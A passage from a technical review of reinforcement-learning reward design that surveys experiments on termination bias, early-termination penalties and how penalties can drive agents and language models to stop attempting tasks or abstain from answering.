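Similar effects appeared with PPO on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With bootstrapping, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. A robot that was told the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before a 300-step limit, when falling would no longer lose it any future reward. Without time information or discounting, PPO learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying alive. This last case shows the termination bias that positive rewards can produce in a policy-gradient method.

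GRPO has no critic, so it doesn't bootstrap, and the distinction matters only through the reward the designer gives to an attempt that was cut off.

### Both errors in imitation learning

Researchers have studied termination bias most closely in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative and so favors long episodes, while another, log(D), is never positive and so favors short ones. The agent therefore has a preference about episode length before it has learned anything from the expert.

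Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a three-state example. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead go back from the second state to the first and repeat the rewarded first move before finishing. With γ = 0.99, this detour lowers the agent's discounted return only if the reward for the first move is below about 2% of the reward for the last one. With a fully trained discriminator, it is about 63%, so the agent gets a higher return by looping.

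In their Hopper experiment, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. It still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is most of what Hopper requires early on. A good score can therefore come from the bias alone. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, however, the same form of reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

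Their remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too, so that the value of ending an episode isn't fixed at zero. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that this doesn't distinguish between good and bad endings. They used PPO on five MiniGrid tasks, some of which an agent can end by making a mistake. In one test they removed the demonstrations and the task reward and gave the agent a constant reward of about −0.69 or +0.69 per step. The table shows how often it completed the task.

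| Task | What ends an episode before the time limit | Success with negative reward | Success with positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 0% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal behind the locked door | 25% | 0% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, one of which is correct | 38% | 0% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 65% | 0% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, even if the red one is still closed | 0% | 0% |

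In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one. Opening only the blue door ends the episode sooner, and the agents never completed the task in the correct order. In DoorKey, only success ends an episode early, and a constant penalty alone sometimes taught agents the whole sequence of key, door and goal. Each task had three training runs, so the intermediate percentages are rough. The test also leaves out the task reward, so it shows the direction of the bias but not whether a reward for success could overcome it.

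Jena and colleagues instead propose a neutral reward, log(D) − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. With demonstrations, agents trained on this reward completed RedBlueDoors 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the negative reward and 70% for their version of the method by Kostrikov and colleagues. But the formula doesn't guarantee neutrality. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that it gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the untrained agent, so agents commonly end episodes early. Jena and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can recover from this, at least on small grids with plenty of demonstrations.

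Different implementations of one algorithm can even have opposite biases. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of small diagnostic tasks, including a pair called EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or end the episode by entering a third. Each step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should prolong the episode, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode early. Two public implementations of the same adversarial imitation algorithm matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third did the reverse. The results of a method that learns rewards from preferences between segments of behaviour varied widely between runs. It compared only segments of equal length, so it never learned how ending early affects the total reward and kept whatever reward its random starting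 weights gave.

### Charges for falling in rewards written by language models

In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) had language models write complete training set-ups for simulated robots, including the rewards. Two tasks were to make Ant, a four-legged robot, and Humanoid walk forward. The paper includes examples by Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with early-termination penalties of 5 in Ant and 8 in Humanoid. In 10 runs per task, the agent's code ran without errors nine times but never produced a policy that met the success criterion.

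The Humanoid reward gives up to 2.3 per step for being upright, facing the right way and keeping the right height, all of which a robot can do without walking. About four steps of standing still offset the penalty for a fall. The positive step rewards and the termination penalty both favour standing safely, and over a long episode the step rewards probably have much more influence.

Je-Gal and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of either penalty. They found the examples by inspecting failed runs by hand, and their explanation focuses instead on how the reward multiplies forward speed by scores for posture and heading, so that a clumsy first step earns almost nothing. The rewards also contain several other penalties. Their own system, which has language-model agents write the parts of a set-up in a fixed order, also included a penalty for falling in its Humanoid reward, and it succeeded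 in four of 10 runs. A policy can therefore learn to walk with a penalty for falling, and these examples are weak evidence about what a penalty of 5 or 8 does by itself.

### Stopping hopeless attempts and charging for them once

An early-termination penalty can also help. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used one in *ESPO*, a version of PPO, to train language models on mathematics problems. A model that makes a wrong step early in a solution normally keeps writing until it finishes or reaches the length limit, which wastes computation and adds noise to the advantages. ESPO stops such attempts and applies a penalty of 1 at that point, without bootstrapping.

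The program decides when to stop an attempt by comparing the log-probability of each chosen token with that of the model's most likely token. It normalises and smooths this difference, then stops the attempt if the result is too large relative to the critic's estimate of the remaining return. A promising solution can therefore contain more unlikely tokens before the program stops it. The program adjusts the threshold to stop about a quarter of attempts, and it stops none until the critic has had time to learn.

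On a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy over three mathematics tests was 73.2%, compared with 71.2% for ordinary PPO, and training used 22% fewer tokens. The ablations give accuracy on one of these tests, AIME 2024:

| Training method | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full ESPO | 46.3% |
| Ordinary PPO | 45.3% |
| ESPO without the initial period for the critic | 44.2% |
| ESPO without the charge | 43.7% |
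| ESPO with random stopping | 42.4% |

The penalty seems to help, since stopping without it did worse than ordinary PPO. Random stopping did worst, as expected from the distinction between termination and truncation. Treating an arbitrary cut-off as a failure trains the critic to assign no value to good partial solutions. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and differences of this size are weak evidence.

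A penalty as large as the reward for success would stop the agent in the running example from trying, but these models start far above the sign threshold. Before this training, the 7-billion-parameter model already solved 40% of AIME problems and 83% of those in an easier test. The penalty also falls mostly on attempts that would have failed anyway. In a check on a smaller model, Li and colleagues let the stopped attempts continue and found that about 2.7% of attempts would have reached a correct answer. The model doesn't appear to have avoided the penalty by giving short or overly safe answers, because its full solutions stayed about as long as under PPO and its entropy fell more slowly.

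Li and colleagues argue that penalizing unlikely tokens at every step would be worse, because the model could avoid the penalty by becoming more certain instead of more accurate. This is plausible, but they ran no ablation to test it.

### When a charge per step helps

A penalty per step can make exploration easier if the agent has no quick way to fail. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to leave it. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) extended the valley to make the exit harder to find. They trained DQN with either +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere or −1 per step and 0 at the goal. They also sometimes returned the car to its starting position at random.

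Moderate rates of resetting sped up learning with the sparse reward because the car found the goal more often. Resetting made little difference with the step penalty, and high rates hurt slightly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the penalty gives the agent a signal on every transition, so finding the goal is no longer the main obstacle. This is probably because DQN's value estimates start near zero, and each visit lowers the estimate for the actions the car has tried, which makes untried ones look better.

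The car couldn't exploit termination bias here because only reaching the goal ended an episode. The program computed the value targets as if no reset had happened, so resets didn't count as terminations.

The benefit doesn't carry over directly to policy-gradient methods, because the step penalty cancels out as long as every episode runs to the same time limit. A policy-gradient agent therefore learns nothing useful from the penalty until some episodes end early. In MountainCar, only successful episodes end early, but in the running example, nearly all the episodes that end early are failures.

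## What have experiments with penalties found?

No experiment in this section trains PPO repeatedly on one ordered-subgoal task while changing only the size of the early-termination penalty, which would be the most direct test of the mechanism. The closest is the maze experiment by Malegaonkar and colleagues, where a mistake incurs a small penalty and sends the agent back to the start but doesn't end the episode. The others penalize all failed episodes equally, replace early termination with a penalty, or add penalties to a language model's reward along with many other changes.

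### A small penalty in a maze with an invisible path

In MysteryPath, an invisible path connects a starting square to a goal. The agent sees the goal and its own position but not the path, which is different in every episode. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start, but the path stays the same. The agent therefore has to find the path by trial and error, remember the safe steps and repeat them after each fall, so every square on the path is in effect a subgoal.

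Malegaonkar and colleagues trained PPO agents with two versions of the reward. In the sparse version, the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. The penalty version also subtracts 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so the penalties cannot total more than 1.

The experiments used six types of network, five with a memory and one without. Each type had ten training runs on each version, and each run lasted 20 million steps. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal near the end of training. The last two columns show results for the penalty version with an exploration bonus added, either E3B or NovelD.

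| Network | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% | 13% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% | 57% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% | 59% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% | 25% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With the penalty and no bonus, all 60 runs ended at 0%. The training records show that these agents had stopped attempting the task. Over the last 80% of training, the median number of falls per episode was zero, and episodes ran to the 128-step limit. The agents' policies stayed random, but only among safe squares. Every episode returned 0 and the critic had learned to predict 0, so its error approached zero. The advantages were therefore also close to zero, and nothing moved the policy out of this state.

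Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because falls are avoidable, but this is strictly true only for an agent that already knows the path. Each episode has a new path, so even the best agent has to fall a few times to find it. The difference is small, however. The GatedDeltaNet agents trained with the penalty and a bonus fell about seven times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.055, and reached the goal in more than half of their episodes.

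Ignoring discounting, an agent that falls k times per episode does as well as one that stops trying if its success rate is k/128. The GRU agents trained with E3B fell about 14 times per episode, so they needed a success rate of 11% to break even, and they achieved 17%. The agents that stopped trying had therefore settled on a worse policy than their own networks could learn. Early in training, however, an agent that falls 40 times per episode would need a success rate of 31%, which none of the networks reached even after 20 million steps without a penalty or a bonus.

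Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of sampling. They report that the agents without a bonus never reached the goal, so the critic had no success to learn from. As evidence, they list when agents using two of the networks first succeeded. In the 12 listed runs with a bonus, the first success took between 337 and 9,376 steps.

These numbers are puzzling because PPO collected 8,192 steps before its first update. In 11 of the 12 runs, then, the agent reached the goal before any training, when the bonus could not yet have had an effect. Untrained agents without a bonus should have had the same chance, so a few of the penalty-only runs probably included early successes too, unless the step counts use some other unit. This would fit the calculation in the running example, where a batch with one or two successes still makes the agent less likely to try.

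### Why the bonuses restored learning

E3B gives a reward at every step, and the reward is larger when the current observation differs more from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD gives a reward only when the agent reaches an observation for the first time in an episode, and only if that observation has been rarer in training than the previous one. With either bonus, pacing between the same few squares earns less than stepping onto a new one. The penalty-free state still exists, but staying in it is no longer the best option for an agent that cannot yet reach the goal.

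E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty for a fall per step, and NovelD's averaged 0.3 times. Both worked about equally well for GatedDeltaNet. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses don't work by outweighing the penalty. The averages don't establish this for NovelD, because it rewards only some steps. Its average of 0.0023 per step adds up to 0.29 over a full episode. If the agent earned that on ten new squares, each would bring about 0.029, nearly four times the penalty for a fall. So NovelD may well outweigh the penalty on the steps where the agent risks a fall.

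A bonus can also be too large. In a test without the penalty, Malegaonkar and colleagues raised the weight of the E3B bonus from 0.03 to 0.1, and both networks they tried had a success rate of 0% after 5 million steps, compared with about 22% at the lower weight. They ran each network only once at the higher weight, but termination bias is a plausible explanation. Even at the lower weight, E3B adds up to about 2.6 over a full episode, more than the reward for success, and an agent that reaches the goal ends the episode and loses the remaining bonus.

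Another variant used no penalty. Instead, the agent earned a tiny reward, at most 0.1 per episode, for stepping onto squares it had already visited. Without an exploration bonus, success fell to between 2% and 7% for the five networks with memory. This reward lowered success nearly as much as penalizing the agent for leaving known territory, as expected if the policy gradient depends only on how the returns of different actions compare.

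### A similar penalty that did no such damage

Malegaonkar and colleagues also tested a penalty in MemoryS13, a grid world where the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and must choose the matching object at a junction. Guessing succeeds 50% of the time. Every action except "done", which does nothing, carries a penalty of 1/845, where 845 is the time limit.

| Network | No penalty | Penalty |
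|---|---|---|
| GRU | 50% | 50% |
| LSTM | 50% | 50% |
| RetNet | 49% | 49% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 76% | 68% |
| Mamba-2 | 86% | 79% |
| No memory | 35% | 50% |

Three of the memory networks did no better than chance (50%) with or without the penalty, so their results can't show whether the penalty makes remembering the object harder. Their agents did keep attempting the task, because an agent that stays near the start scores 0%. The declines for GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 are well within the variation between runs.

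Malegaonkar and colleagues explain the difference by saying that MemoryS13 has no equivalent state where the agent can remain without penalty. But in their appendix they call the penalty-free "done" action a "zero-cost sanctuary", and an agent could repeat it until the time limit. A better explanation is that success is common. An agent that makes 50 moves and guesses has an expected return of 0.5 − 50/845, or about 0.44. Even after 400 moves, the expected reward from guessing is slightly larger than the total penalty. The learning signal therefore has the right sign for any agent that reaches the junction reasonably often.

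On this reading, the two mazes support the idea that the inaction trap needs both a penalty-free state and a low success rate, but they aren't a controlled test of it. MysteryPath penalizes only mistakes, while MemoryS13 penalizes nearly everything the agent does. The tasks also differ in length and in several training settings. A cleaner comparison would remove the unpenalized action from MemoryS13 or make success rarer there.

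### Scoring failed episodes at −10

In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger penalty on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. A typical task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, so the agent has to complete several subgoals in order. The agent has 50 steps and normally gets a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, but in this test it got −10 for failure.

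They trained a language model with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that adds together two advantages for each action. One compares the whole episode with other attempts at the same task. The other compares the action with actions taken in the same situation, either in other attempts or at another point in the same attempt.

| Reward for failure | Success on familiar kinds of task | Success on unfamiliar ones |
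|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 84.8% |
| −10 | 50.5% | 39.4% |

The model still learned a good deal with the penalty, since it solves only about 4% of the familiar tasks without training. But the drop is surprising, because a penalty for every unsuccessful episode should be harmless according to the earlier calculation.

Replacing a failure reward of 0 with −10 is harmless in the part of GiGPO that compares whole episodes. The change doubles the gap between success and failure and shifts the mean, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel both effects. The episode advantages therefore stay the same, apart from the effect of tiny penalties for invalid actions.

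The damage must come from the comparison between single actions, which uses discounted returns. Each action's return is the final reward multiplied by 0.95 once for each remaining step. Suppose two attempts fail at the 50-step limit after passing through the same situation, one at step 10 and the other at step 40. If failure has a reward of 0, both actions have a return of 0 and the comparison favors neither. If failure has a reward of −10, the earlier action has a return of −1.3 and the later one −6.0. If these are the only two actions compared, they get advantages of +1 and −1 only because they happened at different steps.

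This also affects groups in which every attempt fails. Such groups normally give no gradient. In long computer tasks, they are most common at the start of training, when the policy is weakest (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026, *TEV*). With the −10 reward they do give a gradient, but it mostly reflects timing.

A check by Zheng and colleagues supports this explanation. They compared two kinds of action from failed attempts: those that successful attempts had also used in the same situation, and those that they hadn't. The −10 reward gave failed actions different advantages, but the action also used in a successful attempt had the higher advantage in only 55% of pairs, slightly more often than chance.

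Zheng and colleagues tried only one penalty size and don't describe what the agents did instead of succeeding. The normal result may come from an earlier publication, and they seem to have repeated the evaluation, but not the training, with different random seeds. A drop of 40 percentage points is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but it isn't evidence that the agents stopped trying.

### Replacing early termination with a penalty

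*Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) studies problems in which damage builds up over a long time. In its main example, the agent is a simulated bricklayer who starts work at 16 and can continue until 65. Each year, the agent divides its time among seven activities and chooses how hard to work. The main activity earns the most and does the most damage. The career ends early if the main activity's average share of working time over five years falls below 15%, or if the damage becomes too great.

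The first set of PPO agents trained under these rules with no explicit penalty, and their careers ended at an average age of 27.8, always because the share of the main activity was too low. A second set trained in a simulation where the career continued after a violation, but each year with a share below 15% brought a penalty of 1. When Maass and Janzen tested these agents under the original rules, their careers ended earlier, at an average age of 24.7. Half of the 20 runs ended at age 21, the earliest age at which the rule can apply.

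The pattern was the same in a simulated basketball career, where the average final age was 22.6 under the original rules and 21.2 with a penalty. Maass and Janzen pooled the results for penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, so the averages don't show whether a larger penalty did more harm.

Maass and Janzen say that the penalty outweighs the extra reward from the main activity, so the agent does best by avoiding that activity. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their formula, which penalizes the agent for doing too little of it. A more likely problem is that the penalty is the same for a share of 0% as for one of 14%, so an agent far below the limit gains nothing from a small increase and has little reason to change. The agent also no longer loses all its future reward when it violates the rule during training.

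The comparison can't settle this, because the second set of agents not only had a penalty but also had episodes that continued after violations and a different training procedure. The agents also couldn't observe their own history over the previous five years, which makes the rule difficult to learn under any reward.

Restricting the agents' choices worked much better. Maass and Janzen fixed the time shares at values they had calculated with dynamic programming, so the agents had to learn only the effort. All ten runs reached 65, even when the early-termination rule stayed active during training.

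In eight of ten simulation runs, these agents still made the mistake of choosing maximum effort in the first year, and they began doing so within about the first 1% of training. By the end of the career, their score for physical condition had fallen from 1 to 0.52, compared with 0.79 under the policy from dynamic programming. The result was the same whether the agents trained on careers of 13, 20, 30 or 49 years.

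For a simplified version with only two levels of effort, Maass and Janzen show that the first expected update is a quarter of the difference in expected return between high and low effort. The same relation holds in the running example, where the gradient is v/4 when the agent tries half the time. In Maass and Janzen's version, the rewards of effort come first and push the agent towards doing too much, whereas in the running example the penalties for trying come first and push it towards doing too little.

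To test the explanation, Maass and Janzen started ten new runs at a low level of effort. Four avoided the pattern of early maximum effort, compared with two before. They had decided in advance that six or more would confirm the explanation and three or fewer would refute it, so the result did neither.

### Penalties in automatically written rewards

A less controlled experiment used language models that answer mathematics questions. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had one language model write 50 reward functions for training another. They tested each function by adding it to three basic rewards for format and correctness, then training a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 500 steps. Their main measure was the F1 score, which rises with the share of correct answers and falls if the model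 gives no readable answer.

| Training reward | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best single addition to the basic rewards | 0.787 |
| Basic rewards only | 0.609 |
| With "thinking_length_range" | 0.172 |
| With "thinking_no_answer_leak" | 0.105 |
| With "efficiency_vs_accuracy" | 0.059 |

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the three failures to large penalties that apply whether or not the answer is correct. They think these penalties dominated the gradient before the model had found any behaviour with a high reward. They base this on their reading of the reward code, and didn't retrain the model with smaller penalties or with penalties for wrong answers only. But the collapses are far too large to be noise, since three training runs of their best combination of rewards differed by only 0.024 in F1.

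Penalties themselves were evidently not the problem, since the basic rewards subtract 1.5 for a wrong answer and 2.5 for a missing one, and the best single addition subtracts 1 if the model skips its reasoning section. In each case, the model is penalized more for leaving something out than for attempting it, so it can't avoid a penalty by doing nothing.

This may explain why accuracy fell to 2.4% when Ahmadi and colleagues combined five randomly chosen rewards, including "efficiency_vs_accuracy". Judging from the published scores, the model still gave a readable answer to all but about 10 of the 1,319 test questions, and nearly all of these answers were wrong. The penalties evidently severely damaged its problem-solving, but it didn't learn to stay silent. Success also wasn't rare to begin with, unlike in the running example, given that training with the basic rewards alone led to 44% accuracy.

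### How far the results carry over to early termination

Only the MysteryPath experiment documents the inaction trap, because it includes both the success rate and a count of risky actions. In the ALFWorld test, the agents could not avoid the penalty by waiting, and the mathematics model kept answering. Success can therefore fall for different reasons after a penalty is added, and a success curve alone doesn't show which reason applies.

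The size of the penalty in MysteryPath doesn't carry over directly either. An agent that falls 14 times receives the penalty 14 times and needs a success rate of 11% to break even. If the first fall ended the episode, the agent would receive the penalty only once, and the threshold c/(1 + c) would be just 0.8%. But it would also have to complete an unknown path without a mistake, so its success rate would be far lower. Early termination therefore reduces both the total penalty and the chance of success, and which effect is stronger depends on the length of the path. With four possible moves per step, an agent choosing at random would complete a three-step path in about 1.6% of episodes and a four-step path in about 0.4%. A penalty of 1/128 would therefore discourage trying on the four-step path but not on the three-step path.

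## Can the failure be predicted before training?

In the running example, the penalty and the starting success rate determine the direction of the first update. In a real task, the designer knows the penalty but has to estimate the success rate, and may not know all the ways an agent can avoid trying. Researchers have proposed several other quantities that a designer could measure or derive before training, but most of them predict how fast an agent can learn, not whether it will learn to stop trying.

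### Reward variance

GRPO compares each attempt with the mean of its group, so a shaping term affects the update only if it differs between attempts. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, express this through the variance of the rewards in a group. Suppose each attempt's reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the task reward, Φ is the shaping term and β is its weight. Taking each reward's distance from the group mean, squaring it and averaging over the group gives

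Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

In an all-fail group, O is the same for every attempt, so the first term and the covariance are both zero. Only β²Var(Φ) is left, so the policy learns from that group whatever the shaping term favors.

In the running example, Φ is −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and β is the penalty c. With c = 0.1 and an agent that tries half the time, the task reward contributes 0.0040 to the variance over all episodes, more than the penalty (0.0025) or the covariance (0.0004). But with groups of eight, only about one group in 32 contains a success. In the other 97%, all the variance comes from the penalty.

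Variance alone, however, doesn't determine whether the agent learns to try or to wait. A bonus of 0.1 for every miss would have the same variance as the penalty, but the agent would learn to miss. The direction of learning depends on the covariance between trying (1 for a try, 0 for a wait) and the return, which equals the gradient on willingness calculated earlier, x(1 − x)v. The task reward contributes +0.0020 to this covariance, and the penalty contributes −0.0248.

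Li and Shi used the variance mainly to predict whether a reward for partial progress would help. In a software-repair benchmark, the natural measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that a repair passes. They ran a model with 30 billion parameters 156 times without training it, and it never passed a test, so this reward had no variance and could not have helped. On a chain of file operations where the variance was high, a smaller model reached 34% success with a progress reward and 1% without it. Most of their other small training runs failed with or without the progress reward, so few results link the variance to the reward's benefit.

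Before training a model to prove theorems, they also wrote down the easiest way to exploit each of five reward signals. For a penalty on faulty proof steps with no other reward, they predicted that the model would attempt nothing, and all three runs ended with almost no success. This was easy to predict because attempting nothing is the best policy when there is no reward for a finished proof. When they added a credit for useful steps, two runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success.

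*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) connects reward variance to the speed of learning. It studies language models that learn from a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge. If the scores of the starting policy's answers have variance V, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and because the higher derivatives are small too, the gradient can't grow quickly. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The paper also shows that the same reward can have a high variance for one policy and a low one for another, so the designer has to measure the variance with the policy that will be trained.

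This measure alone would mislead the designer in the running example. Raising c from 0 to 1 raises the variance from 0.004 to 0.26 and cuts the minimum time to a quarter, although the larger penalty makes the agent stop trying sooner. The bound rules out fast learning when the variance is low, but high variance doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the right thing.

Razin and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate property from variance. Accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that a reward ranks in the same way as the true objective. In the running example, the task reward ranks a wait and a miss equally, but the penalty ranks the wait higher. About half of all pairs consist of a wait and a miss, so accuracy is about 50%. High variance with low accuracy is therefore a warning sign. But accuracy ignores the size of the reward differences, so it is as low for c = 0.001, which leaves v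 positive, as for c = 1.

### Two definitions of sparsity

Malegaonkar and colleagues propose a classification that needs no measurements at all, only a description of the task. It uses reward machines. A reward machine is a finite automaton that changes state when certain events happen, such as picking up a key, and assigns a reward to each change. In state u, after the agent observes o, takes action a and observes o′, a function L labels the event. The machine then moves to state δᵤ(u, L(o, a, o′)) and pays δᵣ(u, L(o, a, o′)). Two properties matter:

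- A machine encodes a task's reward if every policy has the same expected return under the machine as under the original reward.
- A machine is perfect if o, u and a predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does.

A reward is structurally dense if at least one machine encodes it and every machine that encodes it is perfect, and structurally sparse otherwise. In a structurally sparse task, a machine can reproduce the return while leaving out something the agent needs to remember.

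The second definition uses a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward from the machine and breaks ties at random. Potential-based shaping adds γφ(u′, o′) − φ(u, o) to the reward, where φ is any function of the machine's state u and the observation o, and leaves the best policy unchanged. The reward is potentially sparse if shaping with some φ gives the greedy policy a higher true return, and potentially dense if no φ does. Malegaonkar and colleagues prove that if a reward is dense in both senses, the unshaped greedy policy is optimal.

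In the running example, suppose each subgoal has five actions, one of them correct, and the agent can see which subgoal comes next. The outcome of each step then depends only on the current observation and action, so every machine that encodes the reward is perfect, and the reward is structurally dense with or without the penalty. If the agent couldn't see its progress, a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at the goal would still encode the task reward but wouldn't be perfect. The reward would then be structurally sparse, with or without a penalty for visible misses.

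The reward is also potentially sparse in both versions. Without a penalty, waiting and all actions at the first two subgoals have an immediate reward of 0, so the greedy policy chooses among them at random and succeeds in 1 in 30 episodes. With a penalty of any size, the greedy policy avoids the four wrong actions at each subgoal. At the start it chooses at random between waiting and the right action, and it succeeds in half the episodes. A suitable φ raises success to 100% in either version.

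By this measure, the penalty helps, because it marks the wrong actions. But the greedy policy in the definition uses the expected reward of each action, which an untrained agent doesn't know. A policy-gradient learner may start making fewer attempts overall before it has learned which actions are right. Neither definition depends on the starting success rate, and the size of the penalty makes no difference in this case, so they can't be used to predict when a penalty becomes harmful.

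Malegaonkar and colleagues developed the definitions for another purpose, to explain why the same exploration bonus, E3B, had such different effects. Without a penalty, E3B raised success in MysteryPath from 17% to 63% for GatedDeltaNet but only from 14% to 18% for GRU. In MemoryS13, it raised GRU's success from 50% to 92%. The definitions organize these results after the fact, and the theorem explains only the result on a third task, where the bonus made almost no difference. They attribute the failure under the penalty to the reward an agent loses by exploring, which they treat separately from sparsity.

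### A collapse law for penalized answers

The closest mathematical relative of the running example comes from Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. A language model either answers a question or abstains. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs c and abstaining earns 0. The rule is meant to discourage false answers, and for a rational agent it works: answering pays only if the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), the same threshold as for trying. But a model trained by policy gradient can learn to abstain from everything, including questions it can answer. Che and colleagues show that this requires three conditions:

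- Answering every question would lose score on average.
- The questions share parameters through a bounded measure of confidence, so discouraging one answer discourages others.
- Abstaining is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

If each question had its own parameter, the model would learn to answer almost exactly the questions above the threshold. The collapse therefore happens because learning to skip the questions it should skip also makes the model skip questions it should answer. The running example has only one task, and there the agent loses the chance to become skilled enough that trying earns more reward than not trying.

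One might expect the KL term to prevent the collapse by keeping the model close to its starting point. If the probability of answering, x, is again a logistic function of θ, which starts at θ₀, and the KL term has weight β, the gradient is

x(1 − x)·[v − β(θ − θ₀)]

The factor x(1 − x) multiplies both the reward and the KL term, so both shrink as x approaches zero. In the running example, which starts at x = 0.5, the KL term has exactly the same effect as an entropy bonus of the same strength, so a weak KL term doesn't keep the agent trying.

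Che and colleagues also predict how fast the collapse happens, given the group size G and the number of updates t. They track the loss, which is how far the average reward is below zero, and it shrinks as the model stops answering.

| Method | Probability of answering | Loss shrinks roughly as | Effective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Any | 1/t | c |
| GRPO | Well above 1/G | 1/t² | c |
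| GRPO | Well below 1/G | 1/t | 1 |

The last row follows from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group contains a single answer, then regardless of c, its advantage is √(G − 1) when it is correct and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong. Answering then becomes more likely only if the model is right more than half the time, whereas the designer intended a threshold of 9.1% for c = 0.1.

The middle row assumes that groups are large enough to contain a typical mix of outcomes. A group of eight is too small for that at a success rate of 0.8%. If c is only 0.005 in the running example, v stays positive, and plain policy gradient makes trying more likely on average. GRPO makes trying less likely even at x = 0.5, because most groups contain no success and the division magnifies the small penalty. Some trainers discard groups whose rewards are all equal and draw new ones. Che and colleagues prove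 that this doesn't change the expected reward gradient per attempt, so it can't prevent the collapse.

### How well the collapse law has been tested

Che and colleagues enumerated every possible outcome of a group and confirmed the formula for rare answers to three decimal places, with penalties from 1 to 9. In simulated training, the loss shrank with exponents of −1.49 for plain policy gradient and −2.50 for GRPO. Both are steeper than the predicted −1 and −2, but they differ by 1.01, close to the predicted difference of 1.

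They then trained a four-parameter gate, which decides whether to answer, on data from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The push against answering should grow with the square root of x (a power of 0.5) in GRPO and in proportion to x (a power of 1) with a simple mean baseline. The measured powers were 0.51 and 0.95. Quadrupling the group size should move the point where GRPO switches regimes by a factor of about 4, and the measured factor was 3.8.

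In a test on the complete model, 80% of the training questions were hard (the model answered them correctly 15% to 35% of the time) and the rest were easy (at least 90%). The penalty set the threshold at 82%. In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out easy questions fell from nearly 100% to below 1% within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right at least 94% of the time. In a control experiment, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100%. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse.

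The paper sets numerical limits for its predictions about the gate, and no result fell outside them, although the data didn't allow two of the comparisons. But Che and colleagues chose the mixture of questions to meet their own conditions, so the experiments test the mechanism better than they test forecasts for ordinary training. Two other groups used a penalty of 1 and reduced false answers without making the model refuse everything. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question probably didn't lower the score on those groups' data. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the results were known.

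Che and colleagues make a broader claim about frontier models, based on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that also subtracts 1 for a wrong answer. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 models scored above zero. The claim is that training the others with this rule would at first push them towards abstaining. Training has the most effect on questions where a model is undecided between answering and abstaining. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below a sharp cut-off, these are the questions it is least likely to get right among those it answers. A model with a negative score gets fewer than half of its answers right overall, so answering the undecided questions must also lower its score on average.

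The argument depends on the sharp cut-off, which Che and colleagues assume and describe as the least rigorous step. They didn't train any of these models, and their claim concerns only the initial direction. Newer models have also been released since the scores were measured.

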